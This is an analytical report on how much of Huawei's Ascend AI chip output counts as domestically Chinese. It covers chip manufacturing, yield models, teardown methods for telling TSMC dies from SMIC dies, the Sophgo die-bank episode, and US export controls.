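# How much of China's AI chip output is domestic once foreign-made dies and imported chipmaking tools are taken out

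## What makes an AI chip Chinese, and five ways to test it

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known Chinese line is Ascend, from Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company in Shenzhen. Published counts often include every Ascend as domestic because a Chinese company designed it. That is a reasonable use of the word, but such counts show little about what China could make by itself. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) called it a "common misconception" that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025, is made in China. Huawei designed the chip there, but the memory came from South Korea, most of the processor silicon came from Taiwan, and the factories used American, Dutch and Japanese machines.

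So "domestic" could refer to a chip's design, its silicon, its memory or the machines used to make it, and a chip can be domestic in one of these respects but not another. Following one 910C through its manufacture shows where each enters the process.

### From design to finished package

Huawei's engineers lay out the circuit with electronic design automation software, which turns a description of the chip's logic into a physical blueprint and checks it for errors. The United States restricts exports of such software to China (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*), so even the design may depend on foreign technology. The engineers also have to draw the blueprint for one factory's process, using a kit of rules that the factory supplies.

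The factory, or fab, then prints the circuit on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned plate called a photomask. Developing the photoresist leaves gaps in it, and other machines etch away the material underneath. The fab repeats this, with polishing and cleaning in between, over hundreds of steps. At the end the wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies. A 910C needs two logic dies, which do the computing. Each measures about 665 square millimetres, according to a 2026 report by the research group Epoch AI.

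Two foundries (companies that make chips other firms design) have made these dies: TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC, the largest in China. Patel and colleagues reported that every 910B and 910C that outside examiners had obtained as of April 2025 contained TSMC dies.

Both companies use what the industry calls a 7nm-class process. Grunewald and Phenicie compare this label to "4G" and "5G" in mobile networks, because it names a generation of manufacturing. No part of the chip has to measure seven nanometres. A newer generation fits more transistors into each square millimetre.

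China's 7nm-class chips depend on immersion scanners, which print patterns with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water that sharpens the image. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for these machines. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that a Chinese-built immersion scanner may reach the country's leading chipmakers by the end of 2026 but is not ready for production.

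In one exposure, an immersion scanner can print parallel lines no closer than roughly 80 nanometres apart, centre to centre, but a 7nm-class design has some lines at about half that spacing. Fabs make these finer patterns by multipatterning, which means either printing every second line and then the ones in between, or using extra coating and etching steps to turn each printed line into two. Each extra pass takes machine time and gives the layers another chance to misalign. The trade publication Electronics360 reports that SMIC's yields are getting worse as it moves to quadruple patterning. Newer scanners that use extreme ultraviolet light avoid much of this difficulty, but Chinese companies have no access to them, as the think tank CEIAS notes in *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

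Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land more or less at random across a wafer, so a big die is likelier to contain one than a small die. The simplest model is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an illustration. Suppose 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. The same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. Putting the 910C's 665 mm² into the formula gives about 18%, and the roughly 400 mm² dies of its successor, the Ascend 950, come out at about 35%. These are not SMIC's actual yields, since the 70% is an assumption and chipmakers can often rescue a flawed die by switching off the faulty part. The steepness of the curve is real, though, and Epoch AI thinks it is the likely reason why Huawei moved to smaller dies as it came to rely on SMIC. The teardown firm TechInsights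 made a related judgement in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026): SMIC's newest process works for a phone chip, but yields on much larger data-centre chips will be low.

Next, a machine cuts the wafer into separate dies (dicing), and testers discard the bad ones. The good logic dies are small and last in storage, so Huawei can ship, hide or store them. This allowed it to build a die bank, a stock of finished Ascend dies that it obtained from TSMC through an intermediary. SemiAnalysis counts more than 2.9 million of these dies.

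High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the logic dies with the data they need to work. It consists of stacked memory dies connected through vertical, copper-filled holes. The 910C in a teardown described by Epoch AI had HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only now ramping up production of its own HBM. Even CXMT's stacks may depend heavily on foreign machines. Epoch AI's list of stacking tools includes those from the Japanese firm DISCO for thinning, cutting and temporary bonding, and from the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials for making and filling the vertical holes.

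Packaging joins the compute dies and memory into one chip. Huawei's paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a package with two identical compute dies that share eight memory stacks. In chips of this kind, the parts sit side by side on an interposer, a very densely wired sheet usually made of silicon. China is strong in packaging, and firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Packaging also has a yield, which Epoch AI puts at 80% for Ascends in its model. Failures at this stage are expensive because they can waste both good dies and good memory.

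### Stocks that run out, stocks that keep producing, and flows

The foreign contributions to a 910C behave differently over time, and a subtraction that ignores this goes wrong quickly.

Finished dies, memory stacks and chipmaking machines are all stocks, but Huawei uses up the dies and memory, while the machines keep producing. A stockpile of one million logic dies is enough for at most 500,000 910Cs, whether Huawei uses it in one year or five. A fab whose foreign scanners let it print 50,000 good dies a month (an invented figure) would match that stockpile every twenty months. Removing the stockpile therefore lowers the total by a fixed amount, but the loss from removing the scanners grows with every month the calculation covers.

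Fabs need a continuing supply of spare parts, service visits and materials. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at fabs to calibrate tools and swap parts. For instance, someone has to replace the excimer laser that provides a scanner's light when it wears out. If any of these supplies stops, output may not stop immediately, but it declines at a rate that depends on how fast parts wear out, how many spares the fab has stored, and whether local engineers and suppliers can fill in.

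### The five removal tests

Each test takes one foreign contribution away and leaves the others in place.

| Test | What goes | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Die removal | Logic dies printed abroad, including the die bank | How many chips could Huawei finish with dies printed in China? |
| Memory removal | HBM made abroad, whether stockpiled or smuggled | How many could it finish with Chinese memory? |
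| Import freeze | New foreign tools | How far could output grow on the machines already in Chinese fabs? |
| Service cut-off | Foreign spares and engineers | How fast would output from those machines decline? |
| Tool removal | Foreign tools already installed | What could China print with its own machines? |

A die that SMIC printed passes the die-removal test but fails the tool-removal test, so "made by SMIC" settles only one row of the table. Tool removal is probably closest to what many people mean by "domestic", though it is the hardest test to imagine as a policy. The import freeze is the mildest of the five in the short run, because it leaves the installed base (the machines already in the fabs) untouched and output does not change on the day it begins. Chinese firms have also prepared for it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes them rushing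 to order years' worth of equipment in the gap between an American rule and the matching Japanese or Dutch one.

None of the five tests excludes chips made with foreign photoresist or other foreign chemicals. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that SMIC and CXMT were still receiving large volumes of materials that only foreign firms supply, so even the test that excludes chips made with imported tools slightly overstates how much of China's output is domestic.

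### Why the losses do not add up

It is tempting to count the foreign dies, divide by two and subtract that many chips. This is wrong whenever dies are not the scarce part. A 910C needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so the number that Huawei can finish is

finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

SemiAnalysis estimates that 13 million HBM stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes eight stacks per chip and no packaging losses. With Epoch AI's figure of 80% for packaging yield, the same stacks would make 1.3 million.

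In an example with invented numbers, Huawei has one million dies from TSMC, one million from SMIC and 3.2 million memory stacks in one year, and 80% of packages work. The dies are enough for 1,000,000 chips but the memory is enough for only 400,000, so Huawei finishes 0.8 × 400,000 = 320,000 chips. Without the TSMC dies, Huawei would still finish 320,000, because the remaining dies are enough for 500,000 chips, which is more than the memory allows.

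And yet all 320,000 chips may have TSMC silicon inside. If Huawei used its TSMC dies first, a teardown of any chip from that year would find them, while the SMIC dies sat in storage. "What share of the chips contains foreign dies?" and "how many fewer chips would there be without foreign dies?" sound like the same question. Here the answer to one is 100% and the answer to the other is zero. (The zero may not last. Dies that Huawei does not use this year carry over, and they start to matter once more memory arrives.)

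Removing foreign memory gives quite a different result. If 2.4 million of the 3.2 million stacks are Korean, the remaining 800,000 are enough for 100,000 chips, and output falls to 80,000.

The losses from separate tests cannot be added together either. Suppose SMIC had printed only 600,000 dies. Die removal alone would then cut output by 80,000, from 320,000 to 240,000, and memory removal alone would cut it by 240,000. Doing both would still cut it by only 240,000, because memory would again be the limit and the missing dies would have had no memory to be paired with. Each combination of tests therefore has to be calculated separately with the formula.

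Something close to the first example seems to have happened. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to print enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends of all kinds. They attributed the shortfall to a lack of HBM. This is one firm's forecast, and it depends on the firm's own guess at SMIC's yields. But they also noted that Beijing, in trade talks with Washington, had asked for looser controls on HBM and not for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. One would expect that request if China were short of memory.

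The 2 and the 8 are for the 910C. The 910B has one logic die and half as much memory. Epoch AI believes the Ascend 950PR probably uses no HBM, and a chip without HBM needs a different memory term.

### Who needs the answer

People who write export controls need it because their rules act on different rows of the table. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would act on two of them. Rep. Baumgartner's office, in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, lists a ban on selling immersion scanners to any destination in a country of concern, which amounts to an import freeze for the most important tool. A separate provision is a service cut-off, restricting servicing and technical support at fabs run by SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and others. American toolmakers are already barred from servicing advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron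 still service them, according to ChinaTalk. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. It was still a proposal in late November 2026, when EconoTimes reported Dutch resistance in *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. For a legislator who wants lower output next year, and not just slower growth after that, the servicing clause matters most.

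The other users are people who design international limits on AI computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that such an agreement has to track every new AI chip from the fab to a monitored data centre and halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. They think this is feasible today because the supply chain depends on so few companies: TSMC for advanced logic and packaging, three firms for HBM, and ASML for extreme ultraviolet scanners. China is harder to monitor because it has a foundry that relies on older scanners and a memory maker that has begun to produce HBM. Inspectors would need to know what a state could make outside the monitored chain, at least to check its declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes fab inspections to check that a plant has the capacity its owner claims.

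*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to declare any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (a chip's peak computing rate divided by that of Nvidia's H100). Based on SemiAnalysis's performance figures for Huawei's 384-chip system, a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, so about 20 would reach that threshold. A count made for this purpose should include the die bank, since a hidden TSMC die computes as well as one from SMIC. The die bank has to be excluded from an estimate of what China can keep producing after the bank is empty.

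## Finding out where a die was made

The outside of an Ascend chip does not show which foundry made the die, and Huawei does not disclose it. Huawei never officially released the 910B, which appeared on the Chinese market in 2023 with its makers undisclosed, according to The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024). To subtract TSMC's dies from Chinese output, someone therefore has to buy chips, take them apart and measure them.

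### From the card to the cross-section

Huawei's AI chips are harder to get than phone processors, which anyone can get by buying the phone. The AI chips come on accelerator cards and in server racks, and the known buyers are mostly large Chinese cloud companies. TechInsights got its 910B by buying an Atlas 300T A2, a plug-in card for AI servers, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Huawei has published no documentation for the card or the chip, so a buyer has no specification to check them against.

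Examiners start with the outside of the package, which carries a part number and usually a date code. In *MediaTek Dimensity 9500*, the hobbyist Kurnal (2025) reads a code beginning with 2521 on a phone chip as week 21 of 2025. X-ray tomography, the technique behind hospital CT scans, can show the size of the dies without opening the package.

The next step is to remove the package, which TechInsights did to its 910B by sanding it down. The die inside has its own marking, which may differ from the one on the package. For example, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis* describes a Huawei phone processor with the part number Hi36C0-GFCV110 and a die labelled WH231203. The die label is part of the photomask pattern, so every die made from the same mask has the same label. It identifies the design and is only weak evidence of which foundry made the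 die. Memory dies are easier to trace because the big memory makers manufacture their own designs. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) identifies the exact Samsung part in a Huawei phone.

A photograph of the bare logic die gives its size and floorplan, meaning the arrangement of its cores and caches. Size alone is weak evidence of where a die was made, because it depends on what the designers put on the die as well as on how finely the foundry prints. Kurnal photographed the 910B early on, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared it with the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. The newer die measured 665.61 mm² against 456.25 mm², yet it seemed to have only 25 cores where the old one had 32. A coarser Chinese process seemed to explain this, and the article repeated the common belief that SMIC had made the die. The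 measurements were sound, but TechInsights' examination contradicted the attribution to SMIC.

Examiners study the foundry's own work by cutting slices thin enough for electrons to pass through and photographing them in a transmission electron microscope. They need cuts in two directions because the wiring layers run alternately lengthwise and crosswise, and each cut shows only every other layer end-on. A cut can also land in the wrong part of the die. Ahmad and Wagner were looking for logic in a graphics core and mistook an odd pattern for an unusual logic layout. X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies the chemical elements in a slice, showed that they had cut into the block of memory beside it.

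### Telling TSMC's 7nm from SMIC's

SMIC's successive 7nm-class processes are N+1, N+2 and N+3. TSMC's 7nm-class family includes N7, N7+ and N6. Each process fixes certain distances that a chip designer cannot change. One is the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring gates, which are the evenly spaced strips that switch transistors on and off. Another is the height of the standard cells, which are laid out in rows to form the chip's logic. Each process also sets a minimum pitch for each layer of metal wiring above the transistors. These layers are numbered upwards from M0.

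| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 240 nm | 228 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 40 nm | 32.5 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 57 nm | 38 nm |
| M1 lines per gate | 3 to 2 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 40 nm | 44 nm |

These figures come from Ahmad and Wagner, who took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 and a MediaTek phone chip made on N6. Most of the N+2 column comes from percentage differences they give. They had not taken apart the N+2 Kirin 9020 themselves, so that column is less reliable than the other two. The TSMC column is also a reasonable guide to the older N7, because N6 increased density without tightening the pitches.

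For a 910B or 910C, the columns to compare are N+2 and TSMC. M1 is the clearest difference, at 42 nm against 57 nm. Gate pitch differs by only 6 nm, but an examiner can measure across twenty repeats and look for a 120 nm difference.

M0 can't distinguish the two processes because its pitch is the same in both. M2 could mislead. Its pitch nominally differs by 2 nm between the processes, but Ahmad and Wagner measured about 43 nm on their TSMC chip, which they attribute to sparse wiring in that spot. Anyone relying on M2 alone would have concluded that SMIC made the die. The upper wiring layers are also a poor guide, since their number and spacing vary between designs even within one process. Overall density is too similar to separate N+3 from N6. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6.

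The ratio of M1 lines to gates cannot by itself rule out TSMC as the maker of an Ascend die. A three-to-two ratio would suggest SMIC if N6 were the only alternative, but TSMC also used it on N7+, the process that TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* identifies in the original Ascend 910. A sound attribution therefore needs several dimensions that match the same process.

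A cross-section also shows little about which machines made a chip. Quadruple patterning leaves traces, such as wires of slightly alternating width, and Ahmad and Wagner found them in M0 on N+3. But they declined to say which layers of the TSMC chip had involved extreme ultraviolet light, because their images could distinguish double from quadruple patterning but not one wavelength from another. Such images are even less able to show whether a scanner came from the Netherlands or Shanghai. A teardown can supply the evidence needed to exclude foreign-made dies, and foreign-made memory if it covers the memory, but excluding output that depends on imported tools requires evidence from another source.

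### The Ascend 910B and 910C

TechInsights' finding on the 910B became public in October 2024, when people familiar with a confidential report told Bloomberg that the firm had taken apart "at least one" of Huawei's top accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC (Bloomberg Law, *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*, 2024).

heise online saw three possible explanations. Huawei might be using chips it had stored since 2020, when American rules cut it off from TSMC. TSMC might still be making chips for Huawei, directly or through another company. Or SMIC might have learned to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. TSMC replied that it had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said that it had produced no chips through TSMC since the rules changed that year, and it denied ever having launched the 910B.

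TSMC's statement can be literally true even if an intermediary was involved. Soon afterwards, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese firm that had ordered a chip closely resembling Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C, which it released only to subscribers. In early October it disclosed the main result, that multiple samples contained parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC had made the logic dies. Bloomberg's full report specifies that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, and that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts were in two different samples.

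TSMC's reply may be the best public evidence in either case. *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025) reports the company's statement that the 910C appeared to be made with the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", and that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. A company under scrutiny for breaching export controls has little reason to accept such a die as its own if it could deny it. The reply also rules out two of heise online's explanations, an old stockpile and a clever SMIC copy, because if TSMC halted manufacture in late 2024, it had been making the die until about then.

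The Korean companies' replies are less informative. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said it complied strictly with American export rules and had no business relationship with the companies those rules cover. Both statements are about direct dealings, and in the parts Bloomberg quotes, neither company disputed that the memory was genuine. Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei obtained the parts.

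The logic-die attribution is hard for readers to check. Ahmad and Wagner published micrographs and dimensions for a phone chip, but for the Ascends the public has TechInsights' conclusion without the measurements. TSMC and the American government corroborate that conclusion, and the government's samples were among those that Patel and colleagues counted.

### What a few samples can support

One TSMC die in one 910B proves that TSMC dies reached Huawei. It does not show what share of 910Bs contain them. Suppose examiners open n chips drawn at random and find TSMC dies in all of them. The largest share of SMIC-made chips that the result leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence, is

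largest SMIC share = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This comes to 45% with five chips and is still about 10% with thirty. TechInsights has not said publicly how many 910Cs were in the "multiple samples".

The samples available in practice are less informative than random ones. Several cards from one seller may come from the same production batch, in which case they are worth little more than a single card as evidence. A chip bought while Huawei had plenty of TSMC dies is not evidence about chips finished after those ran low. A single sample can also miss a supplier. Someone who had opened only one of the two 910C chips would have found memory from one Korean supplier and might have assumed it was the only one.

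The same product can also come from either foundry, but a SMIC version would need its own physical design because each foundry has its own layout rules. Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a rough estimate of the difference in size. By that measure, a cell on N+2 takes up 16% more area than one on N6, so a 665 mm² die would grow to about 770 mm² if Huawei changed nothing else. Memory blocks and input-output circuits shrink differently, though, and Huawei could drop a few cores to compensate. If the two versions differ in size, examiners could cross-section one of each and then sort other chips by X-ray, which would make a survey of hundreds of cards affordable. However, public teardowns don't seem to include a SMIC-made 910B or 910C to calibrate against.

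A package can also combine dies from different foundries, which makes its origin harder to establish. TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) describes Kurnal's teardown of a Huawei server processor that reportedly combines computing dies from TSMC with an input-output die from SMIC. The evidence did not settle which foundry made the computing dies. Someone who examined only the input-output die would have called the whole chip Chinese. Strictly speaking, each of the 910C's two logic dies needs its own examination.

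A die's age is harder to determine than its origin. In late 2023 Huawei launched a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a 5nm processor that some observers thought SMIC had made. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that a quick teardown found the same wiring stack and process as in an earlier TSMC-made chip, and a package dated week 35 of 2020, a few weeks before TSMC's shipments to Huawei ended. Since a package cannot be older than the die inside it, the date code showed that the die was made before the shipments ended. A recent date code is much less informative, because a 910C packaged in 2025 might hold dies made in 2023 or just a week earlier, and dies from one mask look alike in either case. TSMC's assurance that the die was not a newer one therefore depends on the company's own knowledge of when it made that design. The die's age matters a good deal when subtracting foreign-made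 dies from China's output, because newly made dies would mean that the foreign supply had never stopped.

Packaging in China makes a die's origin less visible, because the finished chip leaves a Chinese plant with a Huawei part number on it wherever the die was made.

### Newer processes and newer chips

The evidence is good for SMIC's newest process, N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) uses structural and dimensional measurements to attribute the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone, to N+3. At about the same time, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), there were rumours in China that any real 5nm production came from TSMC through third parties. The measurements count against that explanation for this chip, because TechInsights found N+3 significantly less dense than commercial 5nm processes. Six months later a second laboratory,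 built by SemiAnalysis in Oregon, reached a similar result. Ahmad and Wagner's density figure for N+3 is well below the roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre that they associate with TSMC's 5nm process.

Phone chips are also getting harder to examine. Downing (2026) explains in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the Kirin 9050 Pro, from autumn 2026, stacks two dies, and the lower one holds mostly cache and input-output circuits. A photograph from above is not enough to show where both dies were made. If Huawei brings the technique to its AI chips, examiners will need to make more cuts in each Ascend.

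There is little public evidence of where the dies in 2026's AI chips were made. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) reports that Huawei introduced the Ascend 950PR in March, on a card called the Atlas 350, with memory that Huawei describes as its own. No teardown of the chip seems to have been published by early December. Epoch AI and others expect that the 950 relies on SMIC, but this is unconfirmed, and most people also expected the 910B to be made by SMIC.

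For other Chinese designers, the argument that a die was made in China often rests on US blacklisting. American Affairs reports that SMIC has allotted some capacity to Biren, MetaX, Enflame, Moore Threads and Sophgo, which are barred from using TSMC because they are blacklisted. But TSMC made dies for Huawei while Huawei was under the same kind of ban, so a ban is weaker evidence than a cross-section of the die. Results for Huawei also don't apply to Cambricon, Hygon or Baidu, whose chips need to be examined separately.

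### China's listing of TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, six days after the 910C findings appeared in the press, China added 14 foreign organisations, including TechInsights and its branches, to its unreliable entity list. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused listed entities of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, of making "egregious statements concerning China" and of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. American Affairs attributes the listing of TechInsights to its reporting on Huawei designs made at TSMC. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the ministry did not mention the teardowns in its statement.

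The order bars the listed firms from trading with China or making new investments there. It also forbids organisations and individuals in China to deal or cooperate with them, and specifically to give them data or sensitive information, according to China Daily's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025). Earlier listings relied mainly on the trade and investment bans, according to *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025) from CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control centre. The ban on dealings matters most to a teardown firm, because a Chinese reseller who supplies it with a card or explains where the card came from now breaks Chinese law.

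TechInsights continued to analyse Chinese chips after the listing. It published its Kirin 9030 result two months later, and its more detailed *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the lithography masks layer by layer. But both chips came from phones, which travellers can carry out of China. Ascend cards are rarer, and rack-sized systems are even harder to move unnoticed. The listing will probably lead to fewer AI-chip samples, with poorer records of where they came from. Sources inside the industry are also becoming scarcer. American Affairs mentions 2024 guidance in which China's semiconductor association told members to be careful when talking to foreigners.

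SemiAnalysis says its laboratory concentrates on data-centre hardware and that it plans to do Ascend teardowns. It competes directly with TechInsights, so each firm has a commercial reason to catch the other's mistakes. Samples may also become easier to find outside China. Uko (2026), in *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*, reports that Huawei plans to sell Ascend 950 systems in South Korea in clusters of 8,192 chips. A buyer there could give a few chips to a laboratory without asking anyone in China.

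## Counting and subtracting the dies made at TSMC

Neither TSMC nor Huawei has published the number of dies TSMC made for Huawei, and teardowns cannot show it. The two available figures come from unnamed government officials and from SemiAnalysis, which sells its data and explains only part of its method. Both figures can be checked against wafer prices and Huawei's shipments.

### How Sophgo obtained the dies

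American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so Huawei needed to get dies through a customer that TSMC would still serve. One such customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with the cryptocurrency-mining firm Bitmain. The House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company and says it ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if they were its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025).

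The scheme was simple because a buyer could lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, blamed TSMC's weak vetting of end customers.

In the autumn of 2024, TSMC received a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's processor and reported it to the US Commerce Department, according to Li in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. After TechInsights' finding on the 910B, TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7nm or better that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the restricted trade list that already included Huawei.

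Whether TSMC itself will be penalized is still undecided. In April 2025, Claims Journal carried a Reuters report that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Patel and colleagues wrote that month as if the fine were already under way, but the House Select Committee on China still called it "potential" in August 2026. No settlement seems to have followed by early December.

The law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. Recent settlements have varied widely. Applied Materials paid the maximum, $252 million for $126 million of equipment (Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, 2026). Bosch paid half the value of its sales to Huawei (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million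 in ‘illicit’ sales*, 2026). Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for $1.1 billion of disk drives, or about 27%. If TSMC's wafers were worth $500 million, as Patel and colleagues estimate, these ratios would give penalties of $1 billion, $250 million and $136 million.

Tom's Hardware reports that the department normally begins a formal case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the dates and values of the transactions. Such a letter to TSMC would probably be better evidence of the size of the die bank than anything now public.

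### New rules for foundries

The Commerce Department responded to the Sophgo episode in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry had to presume that any logic chip made on a 14/16nm or finer process was a restricted AI chip and needed an export licence, unless one of several exceptions applied. One exception covered chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, and another covered somewhat larger chips without HBM.

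An Ascend die would probably have failed the first of these if it had been described honestly. To stay under 30 billion transistors, a 665 mm² die would have to average less than about 45 million per square millimetre, and TSMC's 7nm-class processes can fit more than twice that. But the exceptions left room for smaller dies. The House Select Committee on China complained in an April 2026 report that a Chinese designer could stay just under the transistor limit, leave out HBM, and still get an AI chip that performed above the export threshold.

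The rule also had a legal weakness because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement in another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) and the House committee's August letter both raised this problem. The gap mattered most for dies sent to designers outside China, where another company like Sophgo might set up. The House committee thought TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule anyway.

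A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and narrows the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. TSMC then told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16nm and below unless the customer has a licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC also wants closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. These checks might have exposed Sophgo in 2023, but they don't affect the dies Huawei already had.

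### Two million or 2.9 million

The lower count appeared in early 2025 in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made "more than 2 million" 910B logic dies and that Huawei had all of them, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Officials investigating TSMC might well have seen its order records, but CSIS does not name the officials, and the figure is a minimum.

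Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* equates two million dies to about 750,000 finished 910Cs. Each 910C uses two dies, so two million would make a million chips if every package worked. The 750,000 figure therefore implies that about three in four do.

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis put the number of dies at more than 2.9 million and estimated that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers through Sophgo. Patel and colleagues converted the dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those chips would need exactly 2.9 million dies (one per 910B and two per 910C), so the conversion makes no allowance for packaging failures. At Epoch AI's 80% packaging yield, the same dies would make 640,000 910Bs and 840,000 910Cs.

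The House committee's August letter cites SemiAnalysis for both its "nearly three million" dies and the $500 million, so its die count is not a third independent estimate.

SemiAnalysis also reversed its view within six months. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues thought Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers through Sophgo and other design firms, few compared with SMIC's 910B production, which they put at tens of thousands. In April 2025, citing the teardowns, they wrote that TSMC had made the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs.

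The firm had reversed its earlier view. A wafer has room for about 80 Ascend dies, so even 9,000 defect-free wafers would yield only 720,000. Huawei needed at least 36,000 wafers to get 2.9 million dies. The newer view fits the teardown evidence better, but it could still be fairly inaccurate, given how completely the firm changed its mind in half a year.

### What $500 million of wafers could yield

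Foundries usually charge by the wafer, so the money can serve as a check on the dies. Epoch AI uses a similar method for TSMC's newer processes, working back from revenue to wafers. The first step is to find how many whole dies fit on a wafer, for which a common approximation is

die sites = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of the die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second takes off the incomplete dies around the edge. With d = 300 mm and A = 665 mm² this gives 106 − 26, or about 80.

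If 70% of the dies work, each wafer gives 56 good ones, and 2.9 million dies need about 51,800 wafers. The $500 million then comes to roughly $9,700 per wafer.

TSMC does not publish its prices, so the table below shows the yield needed to reach each count at several assumed prices.

| Assumed wafer price | Wafers for $500 million | Die sites | Yield needed for 2.9 million | Yield needed for 2 million |
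|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 62,500 | 5.0 million | 58% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 4.0 million | 73% | 50% |
| $12,000 | 41,700 | 3.3 million | 87% | 60% |
| $14,000 | 35,700 | 2.9 million | over 100% | 70% |

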